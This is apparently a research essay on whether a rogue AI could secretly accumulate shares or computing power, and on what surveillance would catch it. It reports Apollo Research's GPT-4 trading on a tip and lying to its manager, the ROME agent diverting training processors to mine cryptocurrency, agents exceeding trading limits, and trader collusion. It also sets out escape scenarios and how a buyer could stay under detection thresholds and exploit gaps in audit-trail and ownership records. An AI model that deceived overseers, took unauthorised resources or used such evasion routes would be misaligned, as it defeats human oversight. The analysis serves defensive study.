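The purchase in the second row costs as much as the 5% stake in the first section. Renting 0.13% of the world's AI computing power would hardly affect the market price, especially if the buyer split the order among several providers. The shares in the table are too high for late 2026, because the world total has kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A buyer who wants a fixed amount of computing power therefore needs a smaller share of the market every year, while one who wants to keep pace with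 the leading AI companies has to spend more and more.

A million chips would need more power than the largest data centre provides, and few cloud companies could supply even a tenth of them to one customer without senior managers knowing. A buyer would become one of a provider's major customers at a smaller size, perhaps around tens of thousands of chips. Economists have measured how large purchases of shares affect prices, but no one has done the same for rented computing power, so this estimate is based only on the size of the purchase.

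Even for the smallest rental in the table, the provider has the customer's account and payment details and can see how heavily the customer uses the machines, but it may not know who is behind the account. The trade in restricted chips shows how large this gap in knowledge can be. American law limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, and only a few companies make them. Yet the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of the chips into China in 2024. Even researchers looking for the chips could not estimate their number to within a factor of ten.

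Computing power is harder for an AI to acquire anonymously than shares because of suppliers and physical sites. Market prices would add little to that difficulty unless the AI wanted several per cent of the world's supply.

### What exposed the buyers

The table brings together the five cases. For Archegos it covers only ViacomCBS.

| Case | Amount | Share of the market | Time taken | Price before disclosure | Who already knew | What revealed it |
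|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet wheat, 1972 | 428 million bushels, about $700 million | Over a quarter of the US crop | About six weeks | Up 7% by 2 August | Six exporters, each its own sales | A trade publication, after anonymous calls |
| Porsche, 2008 | Shares and options on 74.1% of Volkswagen | All but 5.8% of the shares, after Lower Saxony's | About three years | More than doubled, with part of the stake public | Maple Bank | Porsche's announcement |
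| Archegos, 2021 | 286 million shares, $28.6 billion | Over half of the freely traded shares | Mostly nine months | About four times higher | About a dozen banks, each its own part | Default |
| Bitcoin sale, 2025 | 80,000 coins, over $9 billion | 0.4% of all bitcoin | A few weeks | Little change | Galaxy | Blockchain transfers, then Galaxy's announcement |
| OpenAI memory, 2025 | A target of 900,000 wafers a month | About 40% of world output | Years of future supply | Already rising | Samsung and SK Hynix | A public announcement |

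Nobody identified any of these buyers or sellers from the price. The Soviet purchases moved wheat prices only modestly until reports of them appeared. ViacomCBS's price rose sharply in early 2021, but investors drew the wrong conclusion. Falling prices did affect Archegos and Porsche by triggering demands for cash. Archegos couldn't meet them, and according to Allen and colleagues, they drove Porsche to make its announcement.

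Ownership filings didn't reveal the full position in any of these cases either. The activists in the earlier studies disclosed their stakes in a Schedule 13D, but Archegos held most of its positions in a form it treated as exempt from that disclosure, and Porsche's September filing left out more than half of what it controlled. Counterparties had the best information, because the wheat exporters, Maple Bank, Archegos's banks, Galaxy and the memory manufacturers all knew who their customer was long before the public did. Most had no reason to tell anyone, and they were earning money from the business.

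Like the prosecuted insiders, these five cases are a biased sample, because a buyer who paid in full for a large position and never announced it would not be among them. Purchases made with borrowed money are probably overrepresented, because they are more likely to collapse and attract investigators. The cases prove that a buyer can secretly control more than half of a large company's traded shares, but they don't show how often people try or how many succeed.

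The known cases also make large hidden purchases look easier than they are, because failed attempts leave even less of a record than successful ones. Some would-be buyers must have given up early because a bank refused to lend, a supplier asked too many questions or a rumour pushed up the price, and an AI's first attempt could easily end the same way.

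## AI agents as traders and seekers of resources

An AI would need $500 million before it could buy the 5% stake described in the first section. It could earn the money by trading, but its trades would push prices against it, just as buying the stake would. This limits what it could earn from any single opportunity.

### How price impact limits trading profits

Suppose an AI knows that a share is worth a fraction α more than its current price. Traders call this an edge. If the AI buys Q dollars' worth of a share with a daily volume of V, the square-root law implies that its own buying raises the price by Yσ√(Q/V). On average it pays two thirds of that rise, so

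profit = αQ − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V) × Q

The AI should stop when the price has risen by the whole edge, because any more shares would cost more than they are worth. This gives

Q = V(α/(Yσ))² and profit = αQ/3

In the $50 billion company from the earlier calculation, $500 million of shares trade each day, volatility is 2% and Y is 0.84. The best trade then depends on the edge as follows:

| Edge | Best amount to buy | Share of a day's volume | Profit |
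|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $11 million | 2% | $9,000 |
| 0.5% | $44 million | 9% | $74,000 |
| 1% | $177 million | 35% | $590,000 |
| 2% | $709 million | 142% | $4.7 million |

Doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the AI earns twice as much per dollar on four times as many dollars. Small edges are therefore worth very little in any one share. The profits also depend heavily on Y. A 1% edge is worth $3.6 million at the lowest value of Y in the earlier table and $72,000 at the highest.

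These figures assume the AI can sell at full value once the rest of the market has caught up. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the most profitable amount to buy and the resulting profit both fall by three quarters.

A trader who maximised profit would also be quite conspicuous. Buying 35% of a day's volume with market orders would give a ratio of more than 3 in the order-flow test. But an AI that bought only $50 million, or 10% of the day's volume, would stay well below that threshold and still make about $320,000, more than half of the maximum profit.

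### Whether trading could make an AI rich

People who discuss AI risk online have disagreed for years about how much an AI could acquire before market prices revealed it. Some have suggested that an advanced AI could make 2% a day by anticipating what other traders will do. At that rate, $1 million would become $147 million in a year of 252 trading days and more than $3 trillion in three years. Others reply that returns shrink with scale, because underpriced shares are limited in supply and the AI's own buying raises their price until they are no longer underpriced.

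The formula shows roughly when the second group becomes right. An AI with one 1% edge a day, in a share like the one above, can't earn more than $590,000 a day however much money it has. Starting with $1 million and earning 2% a day, it would reach that limit after about eight months, when it had $30 million. It would then earn a fixed amount each day, reaching $500 million almost four years after it started, compared with 15 months if there were no limit.

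With 100 such edges a day in different shares, the limit would be $59 million a day, and the AI would reach $500 million before its own effect on prices slowed it down. So the dispute is mostly about how many opportunities an AI could find. Optimists about AI trading argue that an AI can examine more shares by using more computers, while a hedge fund can't easily double its brainpower. This is reasonable, but copies of one AI would probably find many of the same opportunities, and a thousand copies trading on the same edge would together have the same limit as one copy.

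The record of Medallion, the most successful known fund, suggests how rare such opportunities are. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, runs the fund. *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, puts Medallion's average return at 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. If Renaissance could have reinvested everything at that rate, $10 billion would have become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Instead, it closed the fund to outsiders and regularly paid out profits, which kept Medallion at around $10 billion for much of its later history. The firm evidently thought a much larger fund would earn less on each dollar.

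At Medallion's 66% annual return, a $10 billion fund makes $6.6 billion a year. An AI with 100 fresh 1% edges every trading day would make about $15 billion, so it would have to be more than twice as good as Medallion. An AI that matched Medallion's return could still pay for thirteen of the $500 million stakes every year if it started with $10 billion. If it started with $1 million, it would need about 12 years to pay for one.

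An AI could read everything companies publish as soon as it came out, and so might do much better than any existing fund, though other traders would have the same kind of AI, perhaps earlier. Someone must also take the losing side of each profitable trade, and investors who kept losing to an AI would eventually trade less.

### Selling skills and knowledge

Trading may not be the best use of an AI's abilities. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) argues that an escaped AI's main asset would be itself. It compares the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and knowledge of the fund's trading strategies. The money is 0.01% of the fund's capital, but the knowledge might be worth closer to 10% of the fund, because rivals would pay for it.

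In their example, a company spends $1 trillion to train an AI, which escapes and offers a copy of itself to a competitor. They assume that a monopoly on the AI would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that the competitor would win 10% to 50% of the market. They estimate that the copy would be worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to the competitor. The upper figure should be $750 billion if their assumptions are multiplied together, but even $50 billion would pay for a hundred stakes of $500 million each.

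Commenters on the essay objected that two competing sellers often undercut each other until little profit remains. The price would also fall quickly if other companies were about to train something similar. Several others disliked comparing resources at all, because an AI might steal money or sabotage a richer opponent instead of outgrowing it. A more practical problem for an AI that wants to stay hidden is that the buyer would know exactly what it was buying, and could report the AI, or keep the copy and refuse to pay.

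An AI could also sell its labour. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid worker, such as a software engineer or a quantitative trader, though he says it is hard to know how fast they could make money in markets. Price impact limits the traders much more than the engineers. If each copy earned $100,000 a year after the cost of its computing power, 5,000 copies would earn $500 million a year. They would need many customers and somewhere to receive the payments.

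AI systems have recently become much better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score measures quality, not income, and prices for such work would probably fall if every customer could use the same model. But the increase makes the idea of a self-supporting AI much less speculative than it was a year earlier.

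Before these results, the evaluation group METR estimated in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that AI agents outside anyone's control would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of one common kind of email fraud. METR was describing a scenario that the agents of 2024 were not capable of carrying out. Still, the estimate shows that an AI could raise the money for a large stake from a fairly small part of an existing criminal market. But fraud victims complain, so this money would attract attention in a way that trading profits don't.

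Running a business is harder than completing a project that someone else has defined. In CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, AI models manage a simulated start-up for 500 days with $1 million in cash. Most went bankrupt, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), but Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47 million. Andon Labs, a research company, then ran a similar test with real money. It gave three leading models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let them run for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result is weak evidence of what the models could do in a year. The simulation gave them enough time, but its customers follow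 rules that a model can learn.

### How language models have traded so far

AI agents already have access to ordinary brokerage accounts. In August 2026 the German investment platform Scalable Capital was introducing a service that lets customers trade through Claude and ChatGPT, according to *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026). Published trials give little reason to think that these agents can beat the market.

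The best-known early trial was Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 for just over two weeks in 2025. Four of them lost more than 40%. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to a combined loss of about 30%. Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX came first with a gain of 22%. A Qwen model also made the most profit in a live currency-trading trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), but two wins could easily be luck.

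Other tests were more encouraging. Most models in *StockBench* (2025) did slightly better over four months than an investor who simply held the shares, and several gained more than 2% while that investor gained 0.4%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also concludes that agents can trade profitably. But the same trading program lost 39% on Tesla shares with one language model and gained 22% with another. In the 50-day live test in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that scored highly in general comparisons were not reliably better traders.

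Short tests like these can't easily separate skill from luck. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market: a rally, a slow decline and a crash. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. The agents' individual decisions did no better than picking a random company in the same industry.

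Wang also found two ways in which backtests, which replay historical prices, can make an agent look more skilful than it is. First, a test can give the agent news too early. A simple rule for trading on company headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let the rule use news from after the market closed. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline appeared at the correct time. Second, a model can remember what happened from its training data. Without any market data, one model correctly named the direction of 75% of share price movements in 2022, because it had been trained on text written afterwards.

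Wang's agents managed only $100,000 each. A $10,000 order in a share like the one in the table would move the price by about 0.01%, so the study couldn't test how much of an edge would remain at a larger scale. The strongest models of late 2026 might also do better than the ones Wang tested, but a company that owned a consistently profitable AI trader would have good reason not to publish the results.

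The largest public record of agents trading real money comes from a company that runs them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded minor cryptocurrencies for 21 days in early 2026. Customers supplied the money and instructions, and the same Qwen model made the decisions in every account. The median account lost about half its money, and 16% made a profit. A 2.3% fee on every trade explains part of the loss. In the company's second group of agents, which mostly used pretend money, 41% of completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The company also tested leading models on 416 situations recorded from this second group and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

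The agents also behaved alike. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. An AI that split a purchase among many accounts to look like many investors would have to prevent such clustering, because a sudden rush of similar orders is one of the easiest patterns to spot.

Hidden accumulation only requires an agent to follow a schedule, which current agents do better than picking shares. One rule in Wang's instructions told an agent to hold 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain, which cut its average shareholding by 30 percentage points compared with otherwise identical runs. But agents don't always respect limits. Customers in Barton and colleagues' second group could set how often an agent traded, and agents often traded far more than the setting allowed if the customer's written strategy called for it. An overseer who wants a firm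 limit on an AI's purchases should therefore build it into the system that sends the orders, as the company concluded about controlling risk.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Several AI traders might coordinate without planning to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a version of Kyle's market with two informed traders. Each was a simple program that used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every possible order in each situation and mostly chooses the order with the highest score. The programs could see the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, but they couldn't communicate.

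Two competing traders normally buy more than would maximize their combined profit, because each ignores how its orders raise the price for the other. In a cartel, both would trade less. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to trade less in this way in a market where noise traders were not very active. They captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and earned about 10% more than competing traders would.

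The programs kept their orders small by punishing departures from this pattern. Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced their profits, and then returned to smaller orders. When the programs no longer received the previous price as an input, the extra profit disappeared.

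In noisy markets, the programs also limited the size of their orders, but for a different reason. If a large order coincides with bad luck, it gets a low score and the program stops trying such orders, so the score stays low even though they are usually profitable. If a large order benefits from good luck, its score is too high, but the program keeps placing such orders and the results soon correct the score. Over time the programs drift towards smaller orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

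Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion because the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the noisy markets, where neither program responds to the other. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) supports this with a test that copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to place a larger order, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. In a market close to Kyle's original, the rival didn't react, and the trader with the larger order made more money. The programs had been placing smaller orders out of habit. Tran and Yu also tried language models in this market, and GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

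Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of practice. At one trade a second during US exchange hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years, and no real market stays the same for that long. The simulations therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show that it is happening on exchanges.

Similar behaviour can arise among traders with large orders to complete. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of neural networks to sell the same asset in a market like Almgren and Chriss's. Each network could observe only the price and its own trades. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at the start than competing traders would, which lowered their costs. When Koulouris and Campajola forced one network to sell faster in the first period, the other also sold faster, and the first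 lost more than it had gained.

Koulouris and Campajola removed nearly all random movement from the price, so each AI could in effect see the other's trades. In a real market, random movement would hide most of each AI's effect on the price, so two AIs that watched only prices would struggle to monitor each other.

If AI buyers learned to hold back, each would leave a smaller trace in prices and order flow, and an overseer would have no messages to intercept. Reading the AIs' written reasoning might not help either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study of AI sellers in which the most collusive model openly wrote that it meant to cooperate, while the model whose stated reasons best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey concludes that written reasoning alone can't reveal collusion.

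### A model that traded on a tip

A single AI can also mislead the people it works for. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They told GPT-4 that it was managing a portfolio for a struggling firm and that its manager needed better results. A colleague then passed it a tip about a coming merger, although the manager had made clear that insider trading was not acceptable.

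In about three quarters of the runs, GPT-4 bought the shares anyway. It then usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade, such as market trends. Instructions not to trade illegally made this less common but didn't stop it completely.

The experiment was entirely simulated, and the researchers designed the situation to create pressure. It shows that a model can conceal the reason for a trade without being told to, but not how often models would do so in ordinary work. It also involved only one trade and one lie, whereas hiding an accumulation would mean maintaining a false account for months while purchase records piled up.

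In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues reran the scenario with a newer open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that it also produced deceptive reports. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity. Across this and several other tests, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. An overseer with access to an AI's internals may therefore have evidence that no market observer could get. The detector might do worse against a model that had learned to avoid it.

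Misuse of a client's money is closer to the problem of an AI that buys for itself. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked a range of language models to act as the head of a financial company that could use its customers' money to cover its debts. Some models took the money often and others rarely, so one model's good behaviour is weak evidence about another's. However, the models were solving a problem for their company and had nothing to gain themselves.

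### An agent that used computing power for itself

In the clearest reported case of an AI taking resources without permission, a coding agent called ROME diverted some of the processors used for its training to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes ROME's development, also reports that the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the network's defences. Nobody had asked for either action, and neither helped with the agent's assigned tasks.

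The developers learned of the problem early one morning, when a firewall run by Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of suspicious traffic from their training servers. At first they suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals. The developers compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that they matched particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused the alerts.

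This is better evidence about motives than a conversation in which a model says what it would do, because the agent actually took the resources. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, which fits the idea of instrumental convergence. But their account doesn't establish why the agent did it. The agent may have been trying commands it had seen in its training data, with no plan for the money. The developers also don't say how much computing power it used.

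The discovery depended on network traffic, because mining cryptocurrency normally requires contact with other computers, and that contact set off the firewall. The developers say their first warning did not come from the training results. An agent using spare processors for work that needed no outside connection would not have triggered the same alert, although records of each processor's activity would still exist. Market prices would not have revealed the mining, since the amount was surely far too small to affect the price of computing power or cryptocurrency.

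### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests whether an AI can hide a large accumulation in a real market, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The trading trials used small accounts, the collusion studies used simulated markets, and the ROME agent apparently did not try to disguise what it was doing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that few studies have observed AI agents trading together in a live market.

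Tests with simulated money can't show how much an AI could acquire before market prices revealed it. Barton and colleagues' practice accounts, for example, filled every order at the current price, so no purchase could push the price up. A simulated exchange could include price impact, but the result would depend on how its designers modelled the other traders, whose behaviour is the main uncertainty.

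An experiment with real trades would be expensive in a large company. The order-flow test needed about 27 days to detect a buyer with a participation rate of 10%, and in the $50 billion company that buyer would spend $1.35 billion before being detected. In a small company with $1 million of shares traded a day, it would spend only $2.7 million. A research group could afford that, especially as it could sell most of the shares afterwards. But it would have to persuade a regulator that buying shares secretly to test detection was a legitimate experiment.

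## Identifying the buyer through records and surveillance

A regulator doesn't have to infer from prices that someone is buying. Every order for a US share passes through a broker that knows its customer, and several other organisations record parts of the same purchase. They learn of it at very different times:

| Record | What it covers | Who can see it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's customer file | The account holder and everything the account buys | The broker; authorities that ask | From the first day |
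| Large-trader registration | Anyone who trades $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month | The SEC and the trader's brokers | Days to register; trades when the SEC asks |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Every order for US shares and listed options | The SEC and the exchanges' regulators | A few days |
| Swap reports | Equity swaps, with both parties | Regulators; the public sees them without names | Usually within a day |
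| Schedule 13D | Stakes above 5%, for investors who may seek influence | Everyone | Five business days after passing 5% |
| Quarterly holdings report (Form 13F) | US shares held by managers of at least $100 million | Everyone | 45 days after the quarter ends |
| US ownership register | Since 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business in the US | Law enforcement and a few others | About 30 days after registration |

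A buyer that takes 10% of the trading volume in the $50 billion company spends $50 million a day. Its broker knows about the purchase from the first order, and the buyer passes the large-trader threshold the same day. Its first orders are in the audit trail within a week or so. The buyer owns 5% of the company after 50 trading days, but the public may not learn its name for another five, by which time it could own 5.5%.

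### Disclosures by investors

Since February 2024, investors have had five business days to file a Schedule 13D, instead of ten days. It is the only public record in the table that covers motive, but it relies on investors to report their own identity, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase. Investors who don't seek influence can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and large institutions generally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to do so. If a fund's managers didn't know that the AI running its portfolio wanted influence over a company, the fund would probably file the shorter form in good faith.

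The quarterly reports cover smaller stakes too, but they show only what a manager held on the last day of the quarter. A purchase made on the first day can be about 135 days old when it becomes public. The reports identify the manager, but not its clients or the person or program that chose the shares.

A third disclosure is made confidentially before the purchase. Someone who wants to hold more than about $130 million of a company's voting shares must generally notify the US competition authorities and wait a set period before buying. Investors who hold no more than 10% and have no plans to influence the company are exempt. As with the Schedule 13D, the exemption depends on the buyer's intentions, which the authorities can't observe directly.

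Swap reporting has improved since Archegos collapsed in March 2021. That November, dealers in swaps on single shares began reporting their contracts to central databases. The SEC can now add up one client's contracts with a dozen banks, which none of Archegos's banks could do alone. The published version leaves out the names, so the public can't do the same. The SEC proposed making very large swap positions public but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

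### Regulators' own records of trading

For decades the SEC investigated suspicious trading by sending brokers questionnaires called blue sheets, after the colour of the paper. It still uses an electronic version. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a broker that receives a request must supply the customer's name, address and tax number, the date the account opened, and details of each completed trade. Blue sheets do not cover orders that the customer changed or cancelled.

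The large-trader rule makes these requests easier to target. A large trader registers with the SEC, receives a number and gives it to every broker it uses. The registration threshold applies to all the listed shares and options someone trades, including through accounts they control indirectly, so purchases in a hundred companies are added together. Brokers also have to watch for customers who should have registered but haven't.

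The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is far more complete. It records each order from when a broker receives it, through every venue the broker sends it to, until it trades or the customer cancels it. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, and they reported that it was fully working in July 2024. It collected 154 trillion events that year. Each customer has an anonymous number that stays the same at every broker, so a regulator can add up one customer's purchases wherever they took place.

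The CAT removes most of the guesswork from the order-flow test because it shows which orders came from the same customer and whether that customer was buying or selling, even when the customer used limit orders. An account that bought 0.1% of a company every day for 50 days would be easy to find if someone searched for it. But the CAT doesn't cover swaps, so when a client buys through a swap, the CAT shows only the dealer's purchases of the shares.

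The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) no longer shows who the customer is, so a regulator who wants a name has to ask the broker. In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection of names, addresses and years of birth for all customers, including companies, and provided for the deletion of those already on file. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) also explains that the broker turns a customer's tax number into a code, which a separate part of the CAT turns into the final, anonymous customer number. The CAT therefore never holds the tax number, and the broker never learns the customer number.

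The SEC decided that the risk of hackers stealing the data outweighed the convenience of having names at hand. This seems reasonable for a single suspicious account, since one request to one broker is enough to identify the customer. But it slows broad searches, because a regulator may have to write to twenty brokers and compare their replies to find out whether twenty accounts belong to the same group. The biggest concern in SIFMA's *Notice of Filing of Amendment to the NMS Plan Governing the CAT*, the brokers' response to a related proposal, was that nobody had explained how regulators would make these requests.

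Most of the other recent changes were meant to reduce costs. The SEC expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. After a series of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. In March 2026, the SEC approved further savings by letting the CAT's operators delete data older than three years and take longer to process new data, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Three years is long enough for most investigations, but at 1% of trading volume, buying 5% of the first section's $10 billion company, whose shares trade less actively than the $50 billion company's, takes 1,000 trading days, or about four years. The operators could therefore delete the records of the earliest orders before the buyer placed the last ones.

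The CAT may also soon have a new owner. In August 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told the exchanges that he wanted the SEC to take it over, and warned that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). The SEC published a formal proposal in November, which is open for comment until 25 January 2027. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress, rather than the industry, would pay (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). A single owner could simplify surveillance, but funding would depend on Congress every year.

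### Who is behind the account

An account number identifies a buyer only if the broker knows who the customer is. Before opening an account, a US broker must check a person's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, the broker generally must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, and one person who controls it. Brokers must also report suspicious activity to the US Treasury, usually within 30 days, without telling the customer.

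These checks happen mostly when an account is opened. They establish that the account holder is a real person or company, but not who or what places the orders afterward. An investor can pass them and then hand the account over to an AI agent.

American law does not generally require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any who train very large AI models, but it had not adopted the rule by late 2025. Even if adopted, the rule would not cover an AI that rented computers through an American company's account.

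Ownership registers are supposed to show who owns or controls a company. Congress created one for the United States in 2021, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report to it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. The register was never open to the public, but investigators could have used it to learn who owned a new company that had begun buying shares. Now they have to rely on what the company's bank or broker knows.

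Britain's register is public and names anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. In the European Union, a 2022 court ruling ended general public access on privacy grounds, so journalists and others must usually show a legitimate interest.

An accurate register could still mislead someone looking for an AI. If an AI misused an investment firm's account, the register would correctly name the firm's owners, who might know nothing about the purchases.

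### How much insider trading regulators catch

Records help only if regulators notice something worth looking up. The best evidence on how often they do comes from insider trading, which the SEC has pursued for decades with a large staff. The agency brings about 50 cases a year. Nobody can count the cases it misses, but *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) estimates how many there are.

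The study uses 453 prosecuted cases from 1996 to 2016, 365 involving mergers and 88 involving earnings announcements. Its model has two equations, one for the probability that someone traded illegally before an announcement and one for the probability that regulators caught and prosecuted that trading.

| Type of news | Announcements with insider trading | Share caught and prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
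| Mergers | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) |
| Earnings | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. On these figures, regulators miss about six cases out of seven.

Multiplying the two merger estimates gives about 27 prosecutions per 1,000 mergers. But 27 prosecutions could also mean that there were only 27 cases and regulators caught them all. To tell which, Patel and Putniņš use facts that should affect either the chance that insiders trade or the chance that they are caught, but not both. A merger with many advisers gives more people the chance to trade on the news. A bigger SEC budget helps regulators catch insider trading, and they assume that insiders pay little attention to the budget when deciding whether to trade.

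This method is much better at showing what makes detection more likely than at estimating the overall detection rate. If insider trading were twice as common before every merger and regulators caught half as large a share of it, the same number of cases would reach court. The method rules out this possibility mainly by assuming a mathematical form for its two equations, so the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table. The estimates did hold up when Patel and Putniņš changed which facts they used.

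The model also treats unusual trading volume before an announcement as something insiders can't control, even though their own trades add to it. And it counts a case as missed if regulators noticed it but didn't prosecute, so they probably notice more than 14% of cases.

Detection improved over the period. For earnings announcements, the estimated detection rate reached about 30% in 2016, after the SEC had received a larger budget and begun to reward whistleblowers. Regulators were also more likely to catch insiders when prices and volumes jumped before the news. *Illegal insider trading*, which also models the offence and its detection separately, found that recent SEC enforcement had deterred some insiders.

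The estimates are much lower for market manipulation. Duke University's *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* (2021), a summary by Patel and Putniņš, cites an estimate that regulators detect and prosecute only one in 300 cases of closing-price manipulation. The estimate comes from the same kind of model, so its overall level is uncertain in the same way.

Catching someone also requires proof. *Detecting Illegal Insider Trading* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) describes research that looked for unusual options trading before 30,975 corporate news events. This trading seemed to help predict the news, but the researchers still called detecting insider trading to a legal standard "a monumental task".

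An AI secretly accumulating shares would probably be harder to catch than an insider trader. In an insider trading case, investigators can use the date of the announcement to decide which days to examine, and they can ask the company who knew the news in advance. A slow purchase gives them neither a date nor a list of people to check. It leaves months of records, which should make the case easier to prove once investigators have a suspect. But buying 4% of a company without telling anyone is usually legal, so regulators may have no reason to open an investigation.

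### One AI among 10,000 buyers

Trading records show how much someone bought, but not why. Pension funds, index funds, activists, founders and foreign governments all build large positions. Because nearly every large hidden buyer is one of these, even a very good test for AI buyers would be unreliable, since many of the buyers it flagged would not be AIs.

Suppose there are 10,000 large accumulations a year and a rogue AI is behind one of them. A test that catches 90% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buyers would flag about 100 ordinary buyers a year (1% of 9,999) and an average of 0.9 rogue AIs. The chance that a flagged buyer is the AI is 0.9 out of 100.9, or about 0.9%.

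The result depends heavily on how common rogue AIs are:

| Rogue AIs among 10,000 buyers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged buyer is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

If there were only one rogue AI, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 before a flagged buyer had an even chance of being the AI. To show that a test was that accurate, someone would have to check it on tens of thousands of ordinary purchases. Nobody has a set of real AI purchases for checking the 90% detection rate, either.

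The test could still be useful. A hundred alarms a year is about two a week, and the SEC's enforcement division planned to have about 1,500 staff in 2017. Investigators would have time to ask each flagged buyer's broker a few questions. They could not reasonably freeze the flagged accounts, because more than 99% would belong to ordinary investors.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests had the same error rates, only about one ordinary buyer a year would fail both, and the chance that a buyer who failed both was the AI would rise to about 45%. In practice the mistakes would overlap. A private fund that trades slowly and gives its broker little information might fail any test for secrecy. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence rather than a better analysis of the same trades.

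### Evidence that could identify an AI

Four kinds of evidence outside the market could help:

| Evidence | Who has it | What would point to an AI | Innocent or more common explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Banks and brokers | Money the AI earned, stole or diverted | Private wealth, or fraud by people |
| Authority over the account | The broker and the account's owner | Nobody approved the purchases | A trader exceeded a limit |
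| A responsible person | The broker; ownership registers | The named person doesn't exist or knows nothing about the trades | Identity theft by people |
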